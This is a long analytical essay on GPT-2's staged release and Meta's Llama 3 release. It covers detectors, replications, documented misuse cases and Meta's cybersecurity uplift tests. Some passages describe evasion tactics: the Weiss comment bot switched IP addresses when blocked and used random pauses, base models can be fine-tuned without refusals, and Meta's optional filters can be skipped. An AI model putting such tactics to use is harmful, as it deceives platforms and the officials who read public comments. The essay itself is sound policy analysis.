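For the November release OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. The detector recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, and it needed roughly 70 words of text to exceed 90%. But versions trained on text produced with one method of picking words sometimes did no better than chance on text produced with another. Versions trained on a small model's text also did badly on a large model's, while training on the largest model's text worked well for all sizes.

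Defenders therefore needed text from the largest model, and OpenAI had published some in May. This partly answers the critics who said defenders needed the full model, because anyone could build a detector from the published samples. But without the weights, researchers outside the partnerships could not fine-tune the full model as an attacker might and check whether their detector still worked.

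Because people write most of the text on a website, even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If a site receives 10,000 posts and 1% of them are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will correctly flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged posts are synthetic, so a site that deleted them all would delete about five human posts for every synthetic one.

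| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

OpenAI said in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. Its own detector never got close to that, and OpenAI said 95% accuracy was too low for a detector used alone.

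A detector that misses most synthetic text can still be useful if it rarely labels human writing as synthetic. The Middlebury researchers tested a detector built for Grover, a rival model, on their extremist text. It identified only a small share of the generated passages but almost always classified the human ones correctly. If such a detector flags even one or two posts in a hundred from the same network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to look more closely.

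In a study that Solaiman and colleagues cite, untrained readers identified synthetic text only 54% of the time, and a tool that highlighted suspicious words raised this to 72%. OpenAI expected websites to rely more on clues outside the text, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Large sites already used these clues against human spammers, so they would still have some defence if text became cheaper to produce.

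### What OpenAI's monitoring could see

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- amateurs with few skills and little money, who might have an ideology to promote or might just be curious
- people with moderate programming ability, who could build a product such as a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments

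OpenAI looked for amateurs and programmers in the public forums where they organise. It found some discussion of misuse, including a small number of explicit plans, but nobody sharing working malicious code. The people in these discussions showed little understanding of machine learning. By November some were talking about spam and phishing, but OpenAI had still seen no code or documentation for either. It believed the early interest came from press coverage, so its own announcement had probably attracted some of the attention it was worried about.

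OpenAI could learn something about amateurs from the absence of strong evidence of misuse, but almost nothing about governments, because state-backed groups do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, that even experts found them hard to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. In addition, the absence of strong evidence dated from a period when the public had only the smaller models.

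OpenAI's inability to monitor governments matters less for judging the release than it might seem, because withholding the weights would not have stopped them. OpenAI concluded that staged release mainly affected low- and middle-tier actors. These were roughly the same people it could monitor, and it saw little misuse from them.

### How long the full model stayed scarce

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to announce that he would publish a full-size copy of GPT-2. He had never worked with this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. The expensive part was access to specialised processors, which Google gave him free through a programme for researchers. Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

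The forum post *the hacker learns to trust* (2019) recounts what happened next. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators talked with Leahy for about an hour. He found them respectful but still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, then persuaded him by arguing that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy kept his own model to himself but stood by most of his original case for publishing it.

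Leahy's copy was poor. In an *Addendum*, he reported that its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better), and he doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but some of his training settings differed. His failure is evidence that copying GPT-2 took more than money and a published paper. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that it is easier to withhold a model that doesn't work, and Leahy agreed that his decision was largely symbolic.

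Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded that August. They also had no experience with language models and used free Google computing, which they valued at about $50,000. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they published the weights. They wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that it wasn't. Like Howard and Zellers, they thought defenders needed large models, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

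The students adapted the code of Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept nearly all of its training settings. Leahy had got his settings wrong, but Grover's code supplied ones that worked. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger versions at first. Even when a laboratory withholds a model's weights, publishing good training code removes much of the difficulty of replicating it.

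Several companies could build such models too. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five replications, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. Other people could use these models only if they were released, however, and some of the groups were careful about that. Hugging Face declined to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size that people could already get elsewhere. Salesforce released its model CTRL, which lets users specify the kind of text they want, with an analysis of the social effects of such models. It had tried out a review process from a project on publication rules at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI.

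Shevlane estimates that malicious users had to wait about four to seven months before they could download something similar to the full GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success. The wait was due partly to the difficulty of building such a model and partly to other laboratories' restraint. It was longer than critics such as Lipton had predicted but shorter than OpenAI's own schedule. From late August, anyone could get the Brown students' model of the same size, so withholding GPT-2 for the last two months or more protected very little.

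OpenAI spent the time on the partner studies, the detector and the monitoring. The reader surveys, at least, could have been run after a full release. But the delay let OpenAI stop the release if the results were alarming. That option had some value in the spring, when nobody had tested GPT-2 on readers, and much less by the autumn.

### Whether withholding provoked the copies

Clark came to suspect that the slow release had backfired, and that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that people built or released CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover partly to correct OpenAI's departure from a norm.

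Clark is almost certainly right about OpenGPT-2. The students subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and nobody needs to spend $50,000 on computing to copy a model they can download. Leahy's project fits as well. Clark's case is weaker for the others. Grover's developers wanted to study defences against fake news, and Salesforce wanted a model that was easier to steer. Neither aim depended on disagreeing with OpenAI. Google had been working towards generating long articles before OpenAI's announcement, and NVIDIA had little reason to train a model five times larger just to prove a point about GPT-2.

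Even if Clark is right about all three, the copies did not make GPT-2 easier to get than an ordinary release would have, since that would have given everyone the full model on 14 February. The copies provoked by the staged release shortened the delay and left behind tools for making more models. To train OpenGPT-2, the Brown students had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages, and they released their version as OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

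The publicity around GPT-2 may also have done more than the withholding to provoke others to copy it. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back models in the same year without setting off a race to copy them, though their models were less interesting to copy.

Opinion on the staged release stayed divided. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned the fanfare.

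### The falling cost of a copy

The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has since collapsed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now maintains a small open training program called nanochat, puts the original run at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's processors running for a week. That is close to the Brown students' $50,000. In 2024 Clark's rough estimate was $250. (The figure of about $20 that circulated that year was for the smallest GPT-2, as Willison (2024) noted in another post.)

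In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat the full GPT-2 model's score on 22 tests. Training took about three hours on eight graphics processors and cost $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better processors, software, training methods and data. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a nanochat run on 14 March 2026 that took 1.65 hours. At Karpathy's price of $24 an hour, that run would cost about $40, roughly a thousandth of the 2019 cost. AI agents working on their own found some of the recent improvements. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites this as a sign that such agents are beginning to speed up AI research.

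Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. That seems right about a permanent ban on models like GPT-2, but OpenAI was trying to delay one model for months. A price falling 2.5-fold a year would only have halved over the nine months of the staged release. Google's free processors and Grover's published code did far more than falling prices to end GPT-2's scarcity in 2019.

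## How GPT-2 was used after its full release

There is no well-known, confirmed case of a malicious campaign that used GPT-2. A student and several research teams showed that it could do some of what OpenAI had feared, and the two most informative demonstrations used the smallest version, which had been public since February 2019. Such misuse became common only after people had access to much better models through chatbots and similar services. GPT-2's benefits are easier to document. Programmers built writing tools and a popular game with it, and researchers have used it for years to study how language models work internally.

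| Feared use | Confirmed malicious use of GPT-2 | What people showed GPT-2 could do | Real cases with later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | None known | Write stories that many readers found credible | AI-written news sites, from 2023 |
| Impersonation | None known, though open parody bots existed | Imitate a person's tweets | Fake dating agency, law firms and officials, 2026 |
| Fake or abusive posts | None known | Write public comments, product reviews and extremist text | Political comments on Telegram, 2024 |
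| Spam and phishing | None known | Little tested | Spam to 80,000 websites and help with phishing, 2025 |

### Misleading news articles

The surveys by Kreps and McCain remain the main evidence that GPT-2 could write passable fake news. It is less clear whether anyone published such stories. For *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 500 million English web pages. The share of pages with suspicious scores jumped at the start of 2019, and the team suggested that better text generators might be one reason.

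GPT-2 is unlikely to have caused that jump, because OpenAI didn't publish even the smallest version until mid-February. The detector also gives high scores to bad writing, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Its scores matched human ratings of language quality so well that Bahri and colleagues proposed using it to find low-quality pages. The pages it flagged included machine translations, text stuffed with search keywords, and websites selling students essays that a machine may have written.

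Machine-written news sites multiplied after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites written mostly by AI in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. In 2024, Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content published to make money. Many of its publishers only want clicks, and OpenAI had not listed this use in 2019 because it was thinking about people who wanted to deceive.

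### Impersonating people online

People used GPT-2 to imitate others on Twitter, but in the known cases they did so openly. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of tweets from 23 bots that imitated 17 people. Ten of the bots ran on GPT-2 and supplied 3,711 of the roughly 12,800 bot tweets. The researchers knew of no misuse, but they had found the bots by looking for accounts that mentioned text generation in their profiles or linked code, so they would have missed any bot whose owner wanted to hide it.

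OpenAI has reported that people used its later models to impersonate others for money. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ChatGPT accounts that it had banned over suspected job fraud. In February 2026, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported further bans on people who had posed as law firms and American officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. GPT-2 could imitate someone's style for the length of a tweet, but it would have struggled to sustain the conversations that a romance scam requires.

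### Fake comments and reviews

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, by the 21-year-old Harvard student Max Weiss, gave the best demonstration of what GPT-2 could do outside a laboratory. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, and saw how much they valued the periods when American agencies invite public comments. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In October 2019 the agency that oversees it was taking comments on Idaho's request for a waiver from federal rules, which would let the state impose work requirements on some recipients.

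Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states. He removed duplicates and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on them, using code by the programmer Max Woolf that anyone could run free on Google's computers. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant.

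A short program on an old laptop then submitted the comments one by one, with random pauses to look more human. The website began blocking Weiss's internet address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. It submitted all 1,001 between 26 and 30 October, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received on the waiver. On 4 November, the day before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

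He recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk to test whether people could tell the comments apart, and excluded those who failed a warm-up test with obvious examples. The remaining 108 each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 of his GPT-2 comments and 50 that others had submitted. They were right 49.63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labelled 69% of the GPT-2 comments and 67% of the others as human. Everyone who saw one GPT-2 comment, which claimed to come from "a physician and health educator", thought a human had written it. More than half of respondents thought a bot had written "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL", which was one of the comments submitted by others.

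Weiss's hand-picking matters more for a large campaign than for a small one. In 2017, a single campaign against net neutrality submitted about 1.3 million comments by swapping synonyms in a template. At Weiss's rate, someone would have to read about 2.7 million GPT-2 comments to find 1.3 million good ones. Weiss suggested that software could filter them by checking keywords, spelling and grammar, but he did not test this. His respondents also spent only about 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official reading the whole set might notice patterns that the respondents could not.

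It is also unclear how much influence a thousand fake comments would have. American agencies must consider relevant comments, but they do not have to side with the majority. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) later argued that even ChatGPT was unlikely to cause new kinds of problems for public comments, given the existing safeguards. That may be true of agencies' decisions, but Weiss's comments would still have taken up officials' time, and the website's safeguards did not stop him.

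Zelikman had worried about this kind of short, varied comment when he defended OpenAI in February. Weiss's study suggests that withholding the larger models did little to prevent such comments, because the model OpenAI had already published was good enough to write them.

*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar result for product reviews in July. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, and a second copy on 560,000 reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. They gave the model a real review and had it write new ones in response. About two-thirds kept the original's positive or negative tone, and a second program could filter out the rest.

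Eighty volunteers then tried to pick the one real review from sets of four. When GPT-2 had written the three fakes, they succeeded 25.9% of the time for Amazon reviews and 28.3% for Yelp reviews, where guessing would score 25%. Software did better, but the best single detector, OpenAI's, still had an equal error rate of 23.5%. At the threshold where it missed fakes at the same rate as it flagged real reviews as fake, it got 23.5% of each wrong.

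An older type of model fooled the volunteers almost as well. They picked out the real review 25.4% of the time on Amazon and 34.6% on Yelp. However, this model could drift off the subject, and in one case it turned a complaint about a shirt into a complaint about a restaurant. GPT-2 therefore added risk more by reducing the skill needed to produce fake reviews than by making them better. Earlier methods needed an expert to train a model and correct its output, while Adelani and colleagues combined programs that anyone could download. They ran their test in a laboratory and did not post the reviews on a shopping site.

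People did covertly post comments written by later systems. In 2024 OpenAI described a campaign that used its models to write short political comments for Telegram, a messaging service. The comments in Russian accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption, and those in English argued that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. Reuters' February 2026 story also covered a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced bans on two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

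According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group of these users invented personas, including Chinese immigrants to America, to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The group also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media sites automatically and manage its activity there. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported on accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

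### Spam and phishing

While monitoring GPT-2's use in 2019, OpenAI found people discussing it for spam and phishing, but no working code. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this was because the model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing template messages reliably. A phishing email has to mention the right bank, ask for the right thing and stop. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, so it might produce made-up news about the bank instead.

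In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had planned mainly for risks such as political disinformation from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The misuse it found included spam advertising dubious medical products, which it had not given much thought to, and people using the model to act out racist fantasies.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes a later spam campaign, AkiraBot, that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a different message for each website. Spam filters look for repeated text, so varying the messages helped them get through, which gives spammers a reason to pay for a language model. The messages advertised questionable services for improving a business's search ranking. The campaign went unnoticed for four months, until the security firm SentinelOne reported it in 2025 and OpenAI closed the account. In October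 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT for help with phishing.

### Nonsense in scientific journals

The closest thing to evidence of real harm from GPT-2 concerns academic fraud, which was not among the four uses OpenAI had warned about. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, in *Tortured phrases* (2021), found papers that replaced standard scientific terms with bizarre synonyms. One medical paper opened a sentence with "A pamphlet of sickness or harmed heart valves". Many appeared in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, which had begun accepting papers much faster.

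The researchers ran OpenAI's detector on 389 abstracts that the journal had processed in under 30 days. It rated 81% of them almost certainly synthetic, with scores of at least 0.9 out of 1. Only 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from the same publisher scored that high. However, 36% of a sample of Chinese abstracts that the researchers had put through Google Translate also scored that high. The journal's papers could therefore have come from a translation tool, a rewriting tool or a text generator.

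Cabanac's *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) later claimed more confidently that fraudsters were using advances in text generation to publish nonsense. The odd synonyms look to me more like the work of software that disguises plagiarism by rewriting copied text word by word. GPT-2 learned from ordinary English, so I would expect it to use the standard terms.

### Why the known cases came later

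The lack of a known GPT-2 campaign is weak evidence that none took place. If Weiss had not written to the agency, his comments would have stayed in the public record and nobody might ever have noticed them. Most of the later campaigns came to light because OpenAI could see what its customers typed, and nobody has such records for a model that people run on their own computers. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that the feared harms "never materialized" before the full release, but the evidence supports only the claim that nobody had documented them.

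Still, large campaigns tend to leave traces, and experts in 2023 did not describe many. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint report from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, discussed machine-written propaganda mainly as something to prepare for. By then, the full GPT-2 had been public for more than three years, and anyone could also download BLOOM, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

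The same report lists what a propagandist needs: an existing model, access to it, a way to spread the text, and readers who are influenced by it. Published weights provide only the first two, and the user still has to get the model running and make it produce something useful. Weiss collected and cleaned thousands of comments, fine-tuned GPT-2 and read through its output. A ChatGPT user can ask in one sentence for twenty comments opposing a waiver, then ask for shorter ones if they are too long.

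Clark believes OpenAI got this wrong in 2019 because it had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread when the tools became simple. He saw the same pattern in fake images, which people abused more once websites and easy programs could make them. Solaiman and colleagues had partly foreseen this in November 2019, when they warned that GPT-2 was hard to use, so somebody had a reason to build a public service for generating text in bulk. OpenAI itself launched such a service the next year, with GPT-3, but controlled who could use it.

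Ease of use explains the timing well, but models improved as the tools became easier to use, so the two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI's reports also cover only people who used its services, so they cannot show what share of operators preferred downloaded models, as some later did with Llama 3. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several models at different stages of their work, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts.

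### Writing tools, code and games

People built useful applications with GPT-2 before its full release. One was Deep TabNine, the code-completion tool that OpenAI mentioned in August 2019. Its developer, a former OpenAI intern, had trained it on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face built an online editor that completed prose in a similar way, and other people used GPT-2 to write poetry or run chatbots. One developer made a system for answering medical questions but described it as a proof of concept that people shouldn't rely on.

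The best-known GPT-2 product was AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game released in December 2019 by Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University. Older text adventures understood a fixed set of commands, but players of AI Dungeon could type anything, and the model would continue the story. Walton had made a first version with the smallest GPT-2 in spring 2019, but AI Dungeon 2 needed the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, which he fine-tuned on existing text adventures. The game attracted more than 100,000 players in its first week. Its stories often stopped making sense, but that is a much less serious problem in a game than in a medical tool.

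### Studying how models work inside

GPT-2's most lasting use has been in research. Scientists who want to know how a model reaches an answer need its weights to record its internal calculations, change them and see what happens. GPT-2 was capable enough to be worth studying, and its smallest version runs on a laptop. Because many teams studied the same model, they could check and build on each other's results.

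*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, were responsible for most of this behavior. Some heads detected that "John" appeared twice, others used this to steer attention away from John, and a third group copied the remaining name into the answer. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, backup heads partly took over. Co-author Buck Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

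In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also from 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where the full GPT-2 stores facts. They corrupted the model's representation of a subject, such as the name of a landmark, then restored its internal values piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring values in the middle layers had the largest effect. By changing the weights in one such layer, they could make GPT-2 respond as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when they rephrased the question.

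GPT-2 could also reveal private information from its training data, a risk that OpenAI had not included in its original list. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, from 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and searched it for passages that the model might have memorised. OpenAI helped them check the results against its unpublished training data. They confirmed more than 600 exact copies, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones. These results gave later developers a reason to remove duplicates and private information from their training data.

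Teachers use GPT-2 for many of the same reasons. The Allen Institute for AI made a web page that shows visitors the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to possible next words. In 2024 Karpathy published a four-hour video in which he rebuilds the smallest version from an empty file. Hugging Face still recorded millions of downloads of that version each month in 2025, but an unknown share came from automated software tests, so the figure doesn't show how many people used it. GPT-2 also remains a benchmark for low-cost training, as in Karpathy's nanochat project.

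### What the delay cost

The staged release did not deprive the public of most of these benefits. Deep TabNine and the early writing tools came out while OpenAI still withheld the full model. Wang and colleagues studied the version OpenAI published on the first day, and most teaching uses that version too.

AI Dungeon 2 is the clearest example of something people might have had sooner without the delay. Walton already had a working game in the spring, and he released AI Dungeon 2 a month after the full model came out. Researchers who wanted to study memorisation or stored facts in the full-size model also had to wait, although the best-known results came a year or more after the delay ended. From late August 2019 they could have used the Brown students' copy, but it was trained on different data, so it could not have shown what GPT-2 itself had memorised.

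A permanent refusal to release the largest model would have limited research much more. Researchers could still have studied the smallest model, but OpenAI would have decided who could study the internals of the largest one and what they could publish about it.

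## Why Meta published Llama 3, and the tests it ran first

Meta's one attempt at a limited release of Llama lasted about a week. In February 2023 it announced the first Llama models and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that banned commercial use. By early March somebody had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where anyone could download them. Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator later traced Meta's open strategy to this "accidental leak". The blogger thezvi, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, objected to the word "accidental" because he thought Meta's way of releasing the model had made a leak inevitable.

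Meta published Llama 2 openly that July and let most businesses use it for free. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic work, describes the Llama family as Meta's response to OpenAI's GPT models. By the time Meta finished Llama 3, publishing weights was its normal practice, and the big cloud companies were already selling access to Llama 2.

### What Meta gave away

Meta published each Llama 3.1 model in two versions, a raw one called the base model and an instruction-trained one. Only the instruction-trained version was trained to refuse requests. Base models are awkward to use as assistants, but fine-tuning can teach them to follow instructions without teaching them to refuse.

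The licence allowed people to use, alter and share the models, including for profit. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed a separate licence. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta wanted a share of the revenue if a company like Microsoft or Amazon resold Meta's work. The April licence had forbidden developers from using the models' output to train other models. Llama 3.1's licence allowed this, provided the names of those other models began with "Llama". A separate policy banned uses such as crime and weapons development. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argues that Meta can't enforce this policy once the weights are public.

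Meta also released optional filters. The main one, Llama Guard 3, is a small model that can check users' requests and the main model's answers. In Meta's English tests, checking both cut the 405-billion-parameter model's rule-breaking answers by 86%, but roughly doubled how often the system refused harmless requests. Such a filter is useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but a criminal would run the model without it.

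In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta described its largest model as comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The best hosted models of July 2024 were newer than GPT-4. Meta's human raters preferred one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to Llama, but they did not prefer Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama. The blogger thezvi collected early users' opinions and ranked Llama behind both, though he thought it was probably the best open-weight model of its size.

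The largest model needed 16 Nvidia H100 processors, spread over two machines, to run at full precision. He therefore expected people to use it mainly to train smaller models.

### Zuckerberg's argument

On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared AI to operating systems, where the free system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold. His argument had five main premises:

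- Openness spreads power. If a few companies control the best models, they also control what everyone else can build.
- Many eyes make systems safer. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its faults and help fix them.
- Large institutions can check small bad actors. If everyone has similar models, governments and big companies will have the advantage because they have more computing power.
- Rivals would steal closed weights anyway. Most technology companies cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, so secrecy would mainly deprive friendly countries, universities and small firms.
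- Meta does not live by selling access to models, so giving them away does not undercut its business.

Meta's business explains why it could afford to publish, but not why publishing was safe. Zuckerberg had given other commercial reasons on the podcast in April. He said Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. He also complained that Apple had stopped Meta from launching features on iPhones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. When Patel asked if Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had embraced openness because it was late to AI. Meta's self-interest could still lead to a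 good decision, but it gave the public no assurance about the next model.

Publishing Llama 3 spread power, because a hospital or university could run a strong model on its own machines and Meta could not cut off its access. But few of these users could train a successor. Zuckerberg told Patel that people could improve a published model only so far before they needed the next generation, which would come from Meta.

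The comparison with Linux is weaker on safety. As thezvi pointed out, a person who runs Linux badly mostly harms himself, so nearly all its users want its faults fixed. Someone who wants a model to write phishing emails sees its refusals as the fault. Public scrutiny can help careful developers make their products safer, but it cannot make other developers adopt the improvements.

Zuckerberg's idea that large institutions would keep small ones in check came partly from running social networks. Meta uses AI to find fake accounts and illegal posts, and he believed it was beating the people behind them. The blogger replied that Meta wins because its tools are better than its opponents', and would lose that advantage by giving them the same tools. More computing power might make up for the loss in spam or hacking, where a defender can scan every message or search its own software for flaws. It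 would not obviously help against a biological attack. When Patel raised this in April, Zuckerberg admitted, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that."

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, thought publishing the largest Llama was beneficial but rejected the argument about theft. He reasoned that a government that steals a model keeps it to itself, whereas publishing makes it available to everyone, including criminals who could not have stolen it. He also thought companies could protect weights more easily than ideas or code, because a thief would have to copy hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed.

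### When Meta would have kept a model closed

Under the condition Zuckerberg gave in April, a qualitative change in a model's abilities would not keep it closed unless Meta also felt that publishing it was irresponsible. He also said he was "very inclined" to think openness would be good, so anyone who wanted to hold a model back had to make the case for doing so.

Patel asked him for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, and said the real question was what Meta would be unable to mitigate. That is a sensible test for Instagram, where Meta can delete a post or close an account. The test is much harder for a published model to pass because, as he conceded, some users would try to remove its protections. Taken literally, his test would rule out publishing any model with a seriously harmful ability, because Meta could not rely on its mitigations to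 last.

Later in the interview, Patel suggested that Meta write down in advance which test results would stop a release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" about risks to human survival. But he said Meta concentrated on harms people could already see, such as fraud and violence, and expected these to remain the main problem for another generation or two of models. Meta published the 405-billion-parameter model three months later without a written threshold. It has since written a policy. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critic's commentary, interprets the policy as mostly meaning that Meta will not release the weights of dangerous models.

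### Whether Llama helped people hack

Meta published its cybersecurity tests on the same day as the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covered eight risks. Four were risks to people who build products with Llama, such as the model writing insecure code. The other four concerned attacks on third parties, and for one of these Meta ran an experiment with human participants.

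Sixty-two Meta employees completed the study. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems to test them), and half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each person had an hour to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then another hour to break into a different one using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers divided the task into four phases: finding what was running on the machine, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. They checked each participant's progress against a record of the commands that person had typed.

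| Group | Phases completed with Llama | Average time per phase with Llama | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 39, up from 32 (22% more) | 9 min 12 s less | 0.34 |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less | 0.75 |

If Llama had no effect, a difference at least as large as the novices' would still occur about one time in three. This probability, the p-value, is far above the usual cut-off of one in twenty, so chance could easily explain their improvement. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". None of the novices took full control of a machine in either hour.

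These results also don't rule out that Llama gave the novices useful help. The 31 novices completed about a quarter of a possible 124 phases without Llama and just under a third with it. Participants' results varied so much that the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledged. They had wanted a bigger sample but ran short of supervisors, volunteers and accounts on the practice website.

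Small effects were even harder to interpret because everyone used Llama in the second hour. Practice from the first hour may have made Llama look more helpful than it was, while tiredness or an approaching meeting may have made it look less helpful. The researchers varied which computer came first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should not have mattered much. If they had given half the participants Llama in the first hour, they could have separated its effect from that of practice.

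Some of the test conditions probably made Llama less useful than it would be to a patient attacker. Participants had only an hour and received no advice on how to use the model. One participant waited for long answers to finish, thinking the observers would want the complete text. The practice computers were among the easiest on the website, so the results may not apply to harder targets.

In a survey afterwards, 22 of the 31 novices said Llama had reduced the mental effort required. This was the survey's only statistically significant result. The experts were less impressed, and one was pleased that "the AI is as bad as I am" at the challenges.

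### Phishing and attacks without a human

In the phishing test, one model invented detailed victims, with jobs and interests. The model under test then chatted with another model playing the victim and tried to get it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. A judge model decided whether each attempt had worked. Each model under test made 250 attempts.

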